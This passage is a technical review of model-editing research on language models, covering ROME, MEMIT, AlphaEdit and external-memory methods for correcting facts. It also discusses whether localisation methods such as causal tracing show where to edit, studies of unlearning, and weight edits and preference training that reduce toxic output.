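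The algebra helps to explain these results, because ROME changes the value stored under the key for "Prince", while the facts about Carminowe have other keys. A model can sometimes work around this by writing out the intermediate steps. *MQuAKE* (2023) tested models on questions that chain several facts together. Models edited with most methods recalled the edited facts almost perfectly but did much worse on the chained questions, and reasoning in steps recovered a substantial part of the loss. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) derived the consequences of each edit from a database of facts and still found a gap of up to 24% between edited facts and the facts they imply, for both ROME and fine-tuning.

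ROME can also change too much. Its key is an average over many contexts, so it mostly identifies the subject and contains little about the question. As a result, *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows, a model edited to move the next Olympic Games from Tokyo to Los Angeles may answer "Los Angeles" to other questions about the Olympics. CounterFact could not reveal this problem because its neighbouring facts have a different subject but the same relation.

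Pan and colleagues blame imprecise localisation. Their method, FiNE, changes only the individual neurons that contribute most to the old answer. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, 84.2% of the answers to other questions about the subject stayed the same after a FiNE edit, compared with 37.4% for ROME. However, the model's text became more repetitive, and on the hardest test of implied facts FiNE scored 17.5%, hardly better than ROME's 16.1%.

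### Many edits to the same model

A developer who maintains a model would need to correct thousands of facts, and ROME's small disturbances add up. Its matrix C stays fixed between edits, so the formula protects the original keys but does not account for facts written by earlier edits. In the follow-up paper *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) found that ROME worked well on GPT-J for about ten successive edits but was already degrading at 32. After 10,000 edits, it scored between 50% and 51% on edited statements, rephrasings and neighbouring facts, which is about chance level because each test compares the probabilities of two objects.

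Their replacement, MEMIT, writes a whole batch of facts at once. It drops the requirement that each new value be exact and minimises the squared error over old and new facts together. With the new keys in a matrix K₁ and the wanted values in M₁, the change is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = M₁ − WK₁

C₀ is ROME's C multiplied by a number that sets how much weight the old facts get. MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what then remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After 10,000 edits in one batch, GPT-J gave the new object a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of edited statements and 88.6% of rephrasings. Its score on neighbouring facts fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. Fine-tuning scored 99.4% on the edited statements but left the model unable to write coherent text.

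However, corrections rarely arrive in one batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested MEMIT by editing 2,000 facts one at a time. ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did, but accuracy on neighbouring facts still declined steadily with MEMIT.

In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent the damage altogether by restricting edits to directions that the existing keys do not use. The example above has no such directions, because (1, 0) and (1, 1) together cover the whole plane. If we add a third dimension in which both old keys are zero, and the new key is (0, 1, 1), the editor can change W from (3, 2, 0) to (3, 2, 4). The new key then gives 2 + 4 = 6, and the old keys still give 3 and 5.

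The set of unused directions is called the null space. AlphaEdit estimates it from the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts and projects every edit onto it. A further term in the calculation protects the facts written by earlier edits. Hardly any direction in a real model is completely unused, so AlphaEdit counts a direction as unused if its eigenvalue of KKᵀ, which measures the keys' strength along it, is below 0.01. The protection is therefore approximate and depends on how well the sample represents everything else the model knows.

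Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, a later Meta model, in batches of 100. The edited model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME. Its scores on six general language tasks stayed roughly stable through 3,000 edits. Its score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, compared with a fall to 51.6% for MEMIT.

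Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the success rates at 2,000 edits and continued to 10,000. The table gives the share of edited statements for which the model assigned a higher probability to the new object than to the old one.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
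| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

At 5,000 edits every model was back at chance level. The edits may have used up the free directions, but that would not explain why GPT-J recovered. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether that recovery is real. Llama 3 8B also lost general ability. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits it also became worse at distinguishing unsafe requests from harmless ones that only sound unsafe.

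AlphaEdit's success also depends on the model's design. It worked on Qwen2.5 but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Gemma-2 rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which probably breaks the assumption that the edit's contribution reaches it unchanged.

Even at 2,000 edits, where the scores looked excellent, the edited models wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan traced part of the problem to the published code for generating text. Replacing that code seemed to fix the output of the unedited models but not of the edited ones, and they could not tell whether the remaining incoherence came from the edits or from another fault in the code.

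### Tests closer to real use

Checking which of two answers a model rates as more likely is a weak test of whether it gives the right answer when asked. *The Mirage of Model Editing* found far lower success rates than earlier studies had reported. Yang and colleagues applied six editing methods to three models, using 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering collections, and scored each model only on questions it had originally got wrong.

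To find out what had inflated the earlier scores, they tested Llama 3 8B on 3,000 of these questions and changed the test in four ways. The table adds these changes one at a time from top to bottom. The fine-tuning column is for a version that trains a single part of the model on each correction, and WISE stores new facts in an additional memory.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
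| Earlier practice | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% | 90.8% |
| Instructions added before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
| Model no longer sees the correct answer as it writes | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
| A language model judges the answer as a whole | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

The last change hurt the results of ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning the most, because it exposed whatever the model wrote after the correct answer. One edit taught a model that April Fools' Day ends at noon on April 1st, but when the model kept writing, it produced "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The third change matters because earlier scoring gave partial credit for matching some words in an answer.

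These figures come from models with a single edit each. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME and MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. Fine-tuning averaged 40.5%, but it scored no higher than 20.4% on unrelated questions, so it had also badly damaged the models. MEMIT did better when all 1,000 edits were made in one batch, but no method reached 30% on Llama 3 8B in the batch experiments.

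AlphaEdit was not among the six methods. Yang and colleagues describe their study as proof that the evaluation problems exist, not as a judgment on every method, and they still consider editing worth pursuing. Developers of newer methods have largely responded by adopting harder tests. *EtCon* (2025), which adds a consolidation stage after the edit, asks the model to reason step by step, lets it write until it stops, and has a stronger model judge the whole answer. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) aims its method at realistic question answering. These developers hold that the first generation of methods was too weak, which is compatible with the criticism.

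### Keeping new facts outside the weights

Another response is to store new facts outside the weights. Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* (November 2026) describes a small language model with an external edit layer. The layer stores each new fact as a record containing the subject's name, the model's internal vector at the point where the answer should begin, and the answer. A record takes effect only if the name appears word for word in the last 64 tokens and the current vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the stored one. The layer then raises the score of each answer token in turn to just above that of the model's top-ranked token.

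Kim added 10,000 facts from WikiBigEdit, a collection of changes to an online database. The model then correctly answered 99.9% of questions about those facts and 97.4% of rephrased versions, while 98.2% of its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, changed by 0.003%. Models edited with fine-tuning or LoRA recalled at most 36.3% of the facts, and their perplexity rose from around 50 to above 1,000. Adding a fact as a record takes about 12 milliseconds, and a person can read or delete the record later.

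An external memory does not guarantee such results. GRACE, an older method of this type, left unrelated answers intact after 1,000 edits in tests by Yang and colleagues, but produced only about 2% of the new answers. Kim's design also does not address the problem of implied facts. A record about Prince has no effect on a question about "the founder of Paisley Park Records", because the question does not contain his name. The old fact remains in the weights and can still influence any answer for which the record is not triggered.

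### Why a behaviour is harder to edit than a fact

Removing a behaviour involves the same matrices as correcting a fact, and a rank-one edit can do either. The side effects are also similar, and in both cases the old response may remain in parts of the network that the edit did not change. But ROME uses the subject's name to compute a key and the correct object to compute the value to store, and most behaviours have no equivalent of either.

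Toxic language can follow almost any words, so a key averaged from the activations of thousands of toxic sentences would probably match many harmless ones too. There is also no single correct output to store, since the model should just write something else. The snow edit to the image classifier avoided these problems because a person could outline the road and supply a picture without snow. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements by using the phrase that describes the action in place of the subject and taking the key from its last token, so it works only when the judgement concerns an action someone can name.

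ICLR Blogposts ranks edits on four levels, from single facts at the bottom to changes in a model's persona or style of reasoning at the top, and associates the top level with training methods such as instruction tuning. A weight edit can change behaviour without a key by removing a direction from all of a layer's outputs, but it then applies to every input, including those the model already handled correctly.

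## Does finding a behaviour show where to edit it?

Since most behaviours have no key, an editor needs some other way to choose where to cut. The usual plan is to find the components that produce the behaviour and edit those. It rests on three premises:

1. Particular components of the network produce the behaviour.
2. Tests such as causal tracing or ablation can identify them.
3. Editing those components works better than editing others.

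Researchers often took for granted the last premise, that finding a behaviour shows where to edit it, and used it to check their localisation. They edited the components they had found, saw the behaviour change, and counted this as confirmation. But this check can't show whether an edit elsewhere would have worked just as well.

### Where a fact seems to be, and where it can be changed

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues compared how much of a fact a layer seemed to hold with how well an edit to that layer worked, which earlier work had not done. They measured both at several layers for each of 652 CounterFact statements. They chose statements that GPT-J completed correctly, so that there was some knowledge to find.

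The first measure came from causal tracing, with the outputs of five neighbouring MLPs restored at a time:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

Here p is the probability of the correct answer. In the Space Needle sentence, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923, and noise cut this to 0.001. A restoration that raised it to 0.462 would count as an effect of 0.5. The researchers scored a layer by its largest effect at any token.

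Edit success was the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

This time p is the probability of the new, false answer. The researchers ran ROME separately at nine of GPT-J's 28 layers, including the first and the last. Facts with a high tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to rewrite there. The correlation between tracing effect and rewriting success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most of the other layers tested.

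The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Both together explained 94.8%, so tracing added almost nothing once the layer was known.

These percentages are a little misleading. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects mainly the failure at the last layer, and there was little other variation for tracing to explain. But the conclusion also holds where success varied more. When the researchers fine-tuned one layer instead of using ROME, the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variation and tracing added 0.2 percentage points. For ROME on rephrased prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9%, and tracing added 2.4 points.

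Hase and colleagues found nearly the same result when they looked separately at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. They did this because most facts might be spread over so many layers that any edit would hit part of them. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of questions, and when they localised facts by zeroing a layer's outputs instead of restoring them.

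### Other versions of the editing task

Perhaps tracing fails here because it finds the old fact, while ROME writes a new one. To test this, Hase and colleagues changed the editing task in four ways that made it more like tracing. They tried each version with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one layer or five. The table uses their example, the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain. The last column gives the most variation that tracing explained beyond the choice of layer, with any of the four methods.

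| Task | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Normal | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noised | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" even more likely | 1.1 points |
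| Fact forcing | Noised | Make "Spain" more likely | 3.2 points |

Tracing results were related to editing success in fact forcing when the researchers used fine-tuning. The relation was statistically significant but small, and the task has little practical use, since it teaches a model to answer correctly when the subject's name is scrambled. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using tracing to choose the layer. Tracing was almost useless for fact erasure, the task most like removing an unwanted behaviour.

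The researchers' tentative explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit to one layer can then override what other layers contribute. They find this puzzling because reordering a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that where information enters the residual stream matters.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" found tracing useful for identifying the subject's last token, where ROME works best. The paper argues that tracing shows where information travels during a forward pass, which is a different question from where to intervene. The tests covered short English statements of fact and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the results might differ for behaviours.

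### Sixteen heads for truthfulness

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) ran a similar comparison on a behaviour. Each attention layer consists of parallel units called heads, which separately bring in information from other tokens. An earlier method, inference-time intervention, had singled out 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned Llama model, as the place where the model encodes truthfulness.

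That method trains a probe, a simple classifier, on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selects the heads whose probes are most accurate. It then adds a fixed vector to the output of those heads as the model generates text. Wang and Veitch scored the answers by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness, so a model could not score well by giving uninformative answers.

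They first compared the 16 heads with 16 random sets of the same size. The chosen heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random ones often had no noticeable effect. This may be weaker evidence that the heads are special than it looks, because the method calculates each head's vector from the same activations it uses for the probe. Where the probe does badly, the vector is probably poor too, so the random heads may have received bad edits.

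A fairer test gives every location the best edit anyone can find for it. Wang and Veitch used a training objective that raises the probability of true answers relative to false ones, and applied it to a rank-one edit in each layer:

new output = old output + (a·o) W b

Here o is the list of outputs from all the heads in a layer, and W is the matrix that writes them into the residual stream. The researchers train the vectors a and b. To confine the edit to certain heads, they set the entries of b for all the other heads to zero.

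Without this restriction, the trained model balanced truthfulness and informativeness almost perfectly. Editing only the 16 chosen heads did about as well, and so did editing many of the random sets, including those that had seemed useless before. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of these edits matched the unrestricted version. The probe had not been especially accurate at any of those five heads.

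The edits were somewhat less local than this suggests. The restriction applied to b but not to a, so the strength of a single-head edit could still depend on all 32 heads in its layer. The paper describes the unrestricted version as fine-tuning the entire model, but that version trained only rank-one additions to the attention output matrices. Neither point restores support for the claim about the 16 heads, since the random heads had the same advantages.

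The chosen heads scored slightly better when the model ranked fixed answers instead of writing its own. They may be related to how the model distinguishes true answers from false ones, even if they have no special control over what it writes.

### Why a successful edit is weak evidence

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. Suppose exactly one of Alpaca's 1,024 heads carried truthfulness, and the best edit to that head was certain to work. In the single-head test, editing also worked on 5 of 24 random heads, or about 21%. At that rate, about 213 of the other 1,023 heads would pass. If a randomly picked head passed the test, it would have about a 1 in 214 chance of being the right one. For the sets of 16, success was so common that it hardly distinguishes one set from another.

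The same reasoning applies to random-edit controls. When an agent taught the small Qwen model to write braces, random columns and random directions had almost no effect. This shows that the chosen values mattered, but the random neurons might also have worked if someone had worked out the best edit for them.

Having many places to edit may be convenient if the only goal is a repair. But a successful repair isn't enough to support further conclusions, for instance that one can monitor a model's truthfulness by watching the edited heads. Wang and Veitch point out that this conclusion would require showing that the location is unique or at least necessary, since changes elsewhere could alter the behaviour without affecting those heads.

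### Self-repair after ablation

Ablation may not show whether a component is necessary, because other components may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact.

The study measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit (the score the model converts into a probability) of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated, which here means replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

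In one example, when the researchers ablated the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less. These reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that directly contributed 1.0 would appear to contribute only 0.3 under ablation. McGrath and colleagues warn that a weak ablation effect doesn't show that a component is unimportant.

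Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. For some tokens the rest of the model hardly compensated for the missing head, and for others it overcompensated, so that removing a useful head improved the prediction. Possibly 30% of the repair came from the way the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing its answer. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies everything that is left.

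Self-repair makes a behaviour harder to remove as well as harder to find. Zeroing the right component may leave much of the behaviour in place, because later layers compensate.

Layers also counteract one another without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, a layer tends to write a vector that partly cancels what the previous layer wrote. In Llama 3.1 8B, doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the contribution had the reverse effect, and the next layer often supplied some of what was missing, especially early in the network.

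The cancellation was selective, with some directions almost completely reversed and others reinforced. This may explain why researchers often have to add a very large vector to change a model's behaviour. Patrawala and colleagues suggest looking for directions that the next layer leaves alone, but have not tested this as an editing method. An editor would then need to know both where the behaviour comes from and how later layers respond to a change.

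### Localisation based on a mechanism

Localisation may have done badly because researchers were locating the wrong components. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that causal tracing and similar methods favour components with a large effect on the output, but these components may only retrieve a fact and format it. Editing them blocks one route to the fact but leaves it available by others.

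Guo and colleagues' alternative uses an account of recall much like the one behind ROME, in which some MLPs look up an athlete's sport and later components turn it into an answer. They edited only the lookup MLPs, which they found by training probes to read the sport from each layer and choosing the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply.

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B to associate a false sport with 16 or 64 athletes from a set of 1,567, and compared different choices of which components to train. The lookup, tracing and random choices contained the same number of parameters, so the lookup edit had no advantage in size.

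The differences appeared in the harder tests. In a multiple-choice quiz, a format the fine-tuning had not used, editing the lookup MLPs beat editing other parts of the model by more than 40% in how often the model picked the new sport. The researchers then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Models with tracing-guided edits recovered up to 63% of the true sports, compared with about 20% for models with lookup edits. Using probes, the researchers also found the original sport almost perfectly preserved in the early layers after tracing-guided edits, but much less so after lookup edits.

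Guo and colleagues present this as a qualification of the 2023 result, and the two are fairly consistent. Both studies found causal tracing to be a poor guide to where to edit. Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether an edit changed the answer to the original prompt, and an edit almost anywhere in the network can do that. The choice of components seems to matter more for whether the change carries over to other formats and survives retraining.

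The advantage was not universal, since most choices of components did about equally well when the researchers edited the model to assign golf to every athlete in one sport. The retraining test was informative only for the smaller athlete edits, because in the other tasks the facts were either too easy or too hard to recover, whichever components the researchers had edited. The method also needs a good account of the mechanism, and the researchers had to analyse each set of facts separately by hand.

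### Planting knowledge in a known place

In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain where a fact is stored, so a failed edit could mean that the localisation was wrong or that location doesn't matter. Two later studies of unlearning (removing specified knowledge from a trained model) separated these possibilities by planting knowledge in weights chosen in advance.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing where a model stores knowledge helps remove it. They taught 7- and 8-billion-parameter models about some invented authors while updating only a random 10% of the MLP columns. They then tried to remove that knowledge by training either the same columns or a different random 10%. The choice of columns made no reliable difference with any of four unlearning methods. With one method on Llama 3.1 8B, the score for balancing forgetting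 against retention was 0.619 for the original columns and 0.625 for the others.

To test whether the unlearning methods were too indirect to benefit from the location, Lee and colleagues instead trained the columns to reproduce, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of a model that had never learned the facts. The wrong columns could reproduce these outputs about as well as the right ones.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about localisation. They planted personal details of invented people in known sets of individual weights, in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and checked whether existing unlearning methods changed those weights. A score of 0.5 means that a method's changes do not distinguish the right weights from the others, and 1.0 means that they do so perfectly. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing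 method scored 0.515, while an "oracle" method that was given the locations of the right weights scored 0.915. The existing method still suppressed the addresses nearly as well as the oracle.

The oracle's advantage appeared later, when Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other people's details and then asked for the forgotten addresses again, up to 200 times per person. The oracle's model leaked the fewest addresses. For phone numbers and driving licences, however, the best existing method resisted this attack as well as the oracle did.

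The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, a method could suppress knowledge without targeting the weights that held it. LACUNA adds some evidence that editing the right weights makes the removal last longer. Lee and colleagues did not test this. But LACUNA's oracle also used a different training objective from the other methods, so its advantage may not come entirely from location. Lee and colleagues kept the objective the same and changed only the location, so their comparison is a cleaner test of whether location matters.

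Both studies also guaranteed the first premise by confining the knowledge to particular weights. Ordinary training doesn't do that, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge in a normal model may not be very localised.

How much the unwanted knowledge overlaps with everything else may matter as much as where it is. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. With all three methods tested, models that represented the unwanted knowledge more separately from other knowledge could forget it with less damage to the rest. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) removes knowledge about particular people from models that handle both images and text. It combines tracing with weight transplants and interference checks to choose which MLPs to change, and finds that the chosen layers are important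 for forgetting selectively.

Names, sports and email addresses are much narrower than most behaviours a developer would want to remove. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) treats the first premise as an open question for hazardous capabilities, which may depend on too many components, or overlap too much with useful abilities, to be removed selectively.

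## Removing toxic language from a language model

Toxic language is a far broader target than an athlete's sport or an email address, but it is fairly easy to measure. Researchers give the model the opening of a sentence, let it continue, and use a classifier to score the continuation from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). They may instead count the share of continuations that score above a threshold. Many take their openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection with a "challenge" set of 1,199 openings that tend to provoke extreme abuse.

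Scores from different studies are not directly comparable because the models, prompts and classifiers differ. The size of the drop within each study and the effect on the rest of the model's writing are more informative.

### Cutting twelve connections

In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) tried to detoxify GPT-2 Small by cutting connections between its components. They treated the model as a graph with 158 nodes: the input, the output, 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. Each component can read the outputs of all earlier ones from the residual stream, which gives 11,611 connections. Cutting the connection from A to B removes A's contribution from what B reads, while all the other components still receive it. This is more selective than ablating A, which may do several jobs. Strictly speaking, it changes the model's wiring rather than its weights, because no weight in a transformer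 belongs to just one such pair.

The researchers used gradient descent to find the cuts. They gave each connection a number w between 0 and 1, and let B read

w v + (1 − w) μ

where v is A's actual output and μ is a neutral replacement, either zero or A's average output. Every w starts at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. Training then adjusts only these numbers to minimise

(loss on ordinary text) − 0.2 × (loss on toxic text) + λ × (penalty for cuts)

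The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so the minus sign rewards bad predictions of toxic text. The ordinary text was 10,000 samples of web pages, and the toxic text came from comments on the forum 4chan that a classifier had scored above 0.9. The factor λ grows during training, so the search first finds cuts that work and then drops the unnecessary ones. At the end, the researchers rounded each w to 0 or 1.

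One run cut 12 connections and replaced their signals with zero. Another, with slightly less weight on the toxic text, cut 84 and replaced their signals with averages. In the table, the worst prompts are those on which the original model scored above 0.9.

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Toxicity | Toxicity on worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Same, after a toxic passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
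| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned on both kinds of text | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| Fine-tuned only to predict toxic text badly | 0.015 | 0.013 | 15.287 | 18.415 |

The 12 cuts had almost no effect on fluency, since the change in loss corresponds to a 1.6% rise in perplexity, but they removed only about a quarter of the toxicity. Fine-tuning on both kinds of text removed nearly all of it and even improved the model's predictions of ordinary text. But when ordinary text followed a toxic passage, perplexity was about 16 times higher than before fine-tuning, so such a model might break down whenever a user swears at it. A toxicity score means little by itself, since the model in the last row scores 0.015 because it can no longer write.

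It is not clear why the cuts work. The search was supposed to make the model worse at predicting toxic text, but with 84 cuts the model predicted it slightly better than the original did (a loss of 4.895, down from 4.954), while writing less of it. Li and colleagues also didn't compare their cuts with random ones.

### Recruiting neurons against toxicity

A permanent weight edit to Llama 2 7B had a much larger effect. In *Model Surgery*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) first trained a probe on online comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless. The probe takes as input the average of a comment's token vectors after the last layer, and classified about 90% of unseen comments correctly. The probe's weights give a vector p that points in the direction of toxicity.

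In Llama's MLPs, each neuron has a gate row g, and the neuron is active on an input x when g·x is positive. Wang and colleagues searched all 352,256 gate rows for the 16,384 that point most nearly in the opposite direction to p. These neurons should normally be inactive on toxic text. The edit adds a multiple of the probe to each of these rows:

g′ = g + αp, so that g′·x = g·x + α(p·x)

Suppose g = (−0.5, 0.3), p = (1, 0) and α = 1. For a toxic input (2, 1), the edit raises the gate value from −0.7 to 1.3, which activates the neuron. For a harmless input (0, 1), the value stays at 0.3. Within each layer, this is a rank-one edit in which u marks the chosen rows and v = p. It activates neurons that push the output away from toxicity and leaves those that promote toxic words unchanged.

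Toxicity on the challenge set fell from 51.4% to 5.17%. On ToxiGen, which tests for subtler hate speech, it fell from 79.1% to 39.9%. The edit changed 67 million weights, about 1% of the model, and the side effects were modest:

| Test of other abilities | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 14.6 | 14.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 39.0 | 37.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 41.7 | 41.7 |
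| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 48.1 | 45.6 |
| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 6.10 | 6.53 |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the angle between the toxicity probe and the vectors for other tasks. The cosine similarity between the probe and the average vector for mathematics problems was 0.02, so p·x is close to zero for those problems. It was 0.07 for BBH and TydiQA, whose scores fell further, but three tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

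They also varied the vector and the choice of rows:

| Edit | Challenge set | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 79.1% |
| Toxicity probe added to the chosen rows | 5.17% | 39.9% |
| Toxicity probe added to random rows | 15.0% | 74.5% |
| Random vector added to the chosen rows | 41.2% | 76.9% |
| Toxicity probe subtracted from the rows most aligned with it | 34.8% | 79.9% |

On the challenge set, most of the effect came from the direction. Adding the probe to random rows achieved nearly four fifths of the full reduction, which fits the earlier finding that a good edit can work in many places in a network. But on ToxiGen, random rows achieved only about an eighth of the full reduction, so location may matter more for subtle abuse than for swearing. Weakening the neurons most sensitive to toxicity did poorly on both tests.

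The edit also compared well with training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, reduced toxicity to 8.5% on the challenge set and 68.7% on ToxiGen. DPO preserved other abilities slightly better than the edit did, but took 6.9 hours on one GPU, compared with half an hour for the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA did much worse than either, and cut the average score on the four ability tests from 35.9 to 22.9. The LoRA result is weak evidence against training, because Wang and colleagues found toxic comments labelled as harmless in the fine-tuning data. They say these errors strongly affected the result, so better labels might have helped a good deal.

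The method also worked on Mistral 7B and CodeLlama 7B. On the larger Llama 2 70B, it cut toxicity from 43.5% to 11.8% on the challenge set, but only from 84.2% to 67.7% on ToxiGen.

### Tracing toxicity to layers

In *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tried to find where a toxic continuation comes from, which neither of the methods above does. They selected 1,298 innocuous-looking openings that GPT-2 XL tends to continue with abuse, and applied causal tracing, the noise-and-restore procedure behind ROME. They used the phrase in the opening that a classifier rated most toxic in place of a fact's subject, and the first token of the toxic continuation in place of its object.

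Tracing pointed to the MLPs in the first six layers, whereas for facts it had pointed to the middle layers. The researchers then used MEMIT, the batch version of ROME, to make each phrase lead to a canned refusal, and compared editing the traced layers with editing random ones.

| Layers edited | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.2 |
| Several traced layers | 53.4% | 105.6 |
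| Several random layers among the first 15 | 37.4% | 133.0 |
| Several random layers anywhere | 28.6% | 106.1 |

The paper's main result, a drop from 62.86% to 28.61%, therefore comes from editing random layers. Some of that drop probably reflects broken text. In one sample, the model edited at random layers kept repeating "provocative prompts", a phrase from the canned refusal, while the model edited at traced layers wrote a fluent story about a crowdfunded video game. When GPT-3.5 graded coherence on a subset of prompts, the traced edits scored 3.29 and the random ones 2.73. Tracing may have found layers where an edit does less harm, or layers where an edit has less effect of any kind.

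Deleting the toxic token worked better than replacing it with a canned refusal. To delete it, Das and colleagues reversed MEMIT's objective, so that the edit lowers the token's probability without supplying a replacement. On about 100 prompts, deletion at traced layers left 22.3% of continuations toxic, compared with 31.3% for the refusal, and coherence was higher, at 3.82. This suggests that fact editing is hard to apply to behaviour partly because the editor must name a correct output. But Das and colleagues tested the model only on the prompts they had edited, so nobody knows whether either kind of edit reduces toxicity on other prompts.

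### What preference training changes

Preference training is a standard remedy for toxic output, and its effect on the weights is quite unlike that of a targeted cut. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to GPT-2 Medium and compared the model before and after. For each pair of a preferred text y₊ and a rejected text y₋, DPO tries to increase

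log [π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)] − log [π(y₋) / π₀(y₋)]

where π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the original. The comparison with the original discourages large changes. The preferred texts were the model's own continuations of Wikipedia sentences, and the rejected ones were toxic continuations of the same sentences. After about 6,000 pairs, toxicity had fallen from 0.453 to 0.208, and perplexity had risen from 21.7 to 23.3.

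Lee and colleagues had already looked for toxic neurons in the original model. They trained a toxicity probe and picked the 128 neurons whose columns were most closely aligned with it. Many of these columns promote swear words, and others promote insults such as "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting just one of the columns from the last layer's residual stream cut toxicity to 0.305, which shows that the columns affect what the model writes.

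DPO barely changed these columns. Every weight vector in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The toxic neurons fired less because the residual stream reaching them had shifted away from the region that activates them.

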